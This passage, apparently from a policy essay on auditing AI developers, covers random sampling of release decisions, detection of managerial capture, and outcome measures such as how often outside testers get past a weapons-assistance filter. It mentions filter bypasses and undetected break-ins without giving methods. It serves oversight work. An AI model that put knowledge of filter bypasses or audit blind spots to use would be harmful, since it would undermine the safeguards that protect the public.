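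An auditor can pick a random sample of decisions and trace each one from the test result to what the managers did. The auditor has to pick the sample, because a company that chooses its own examples will choose good ones. Suppose a developer made 60 decisions in a year about thresholds, filter exemptions and access to new models, and managers ignored the evidence in six of them. A random sample of 10 has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 20 has a 92% chance.

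Sampling is much better at finding habits than single events. If managers ignored the evidence once in the 60 decisions, a sample of 10 would miss it five times out of six, and that decision might concern the release that matters most. Auditors should examine every major release and sample only the smaller decisions.

A sample can also expose capture when each decision looks defensible but the decisions together favour release suspiciously often. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an honest team would favour release. For example, an auditor might find eight doubtful test results, all settled in favour of release. If an honest team would settle such cases either way equally often, the chance of eight in a row is 1 in 256. If most doubtful results are false alarms and an honest team would favour release 80% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 6, so the run is only weak evidence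 of capture. The auditor needs a second opinion on the eight cases from somebody who does not know how the company decided them.

All of this depends on a complete list of decisions. Managers can settle a question in conversation and record nothing, and a company may not know what its own files contain, as Anthropic discovered when its first search for break-ins missed a set of test runs. This is a good reason for the Justice Department to care whether records allow a reliable account of events. A sample with no problems is much weaker evidence if an auditor cannot establish how many decisions there were.

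The best protection against a paper system that imitates a working one is to measure outcomes outside the company's paperwork. For a filter meant to stop a model from helping with weapons, an auditor could ask how often outside testers get past it, how long the company takes to repair each weakness, and whether the repair holds. Staff cannot improve these figures just by writing better documents. Toxic releases were the equivalent measure for American factories that had to plan how to reduce them.

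The share of failures that a company finds for itself is a fairer measure than the total number. Counting failures would penalise the companies that look hardest, as it did in the comparison of known breaches. Suppose one developer finds 18 weaknesses in its filter and outsiders find two more, while another developer finds two and outsiders find three. The first has four times as many known weaknesses, but it found 90% of them itself, against 40% at the second. This matches the prosecutors' view that early detection counts in a company's favour.

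Companies could learn to raise that share by logging trivial faults as discoveries, so an outside body would have to define what counts as one. The bigger difficulty is that catastrophes are too rare to measure. A filter's record against ordinary users and paid testers gives some idea of how it would perform against a skilled group planning an attack, but such a group would try to leave no trace in the data.
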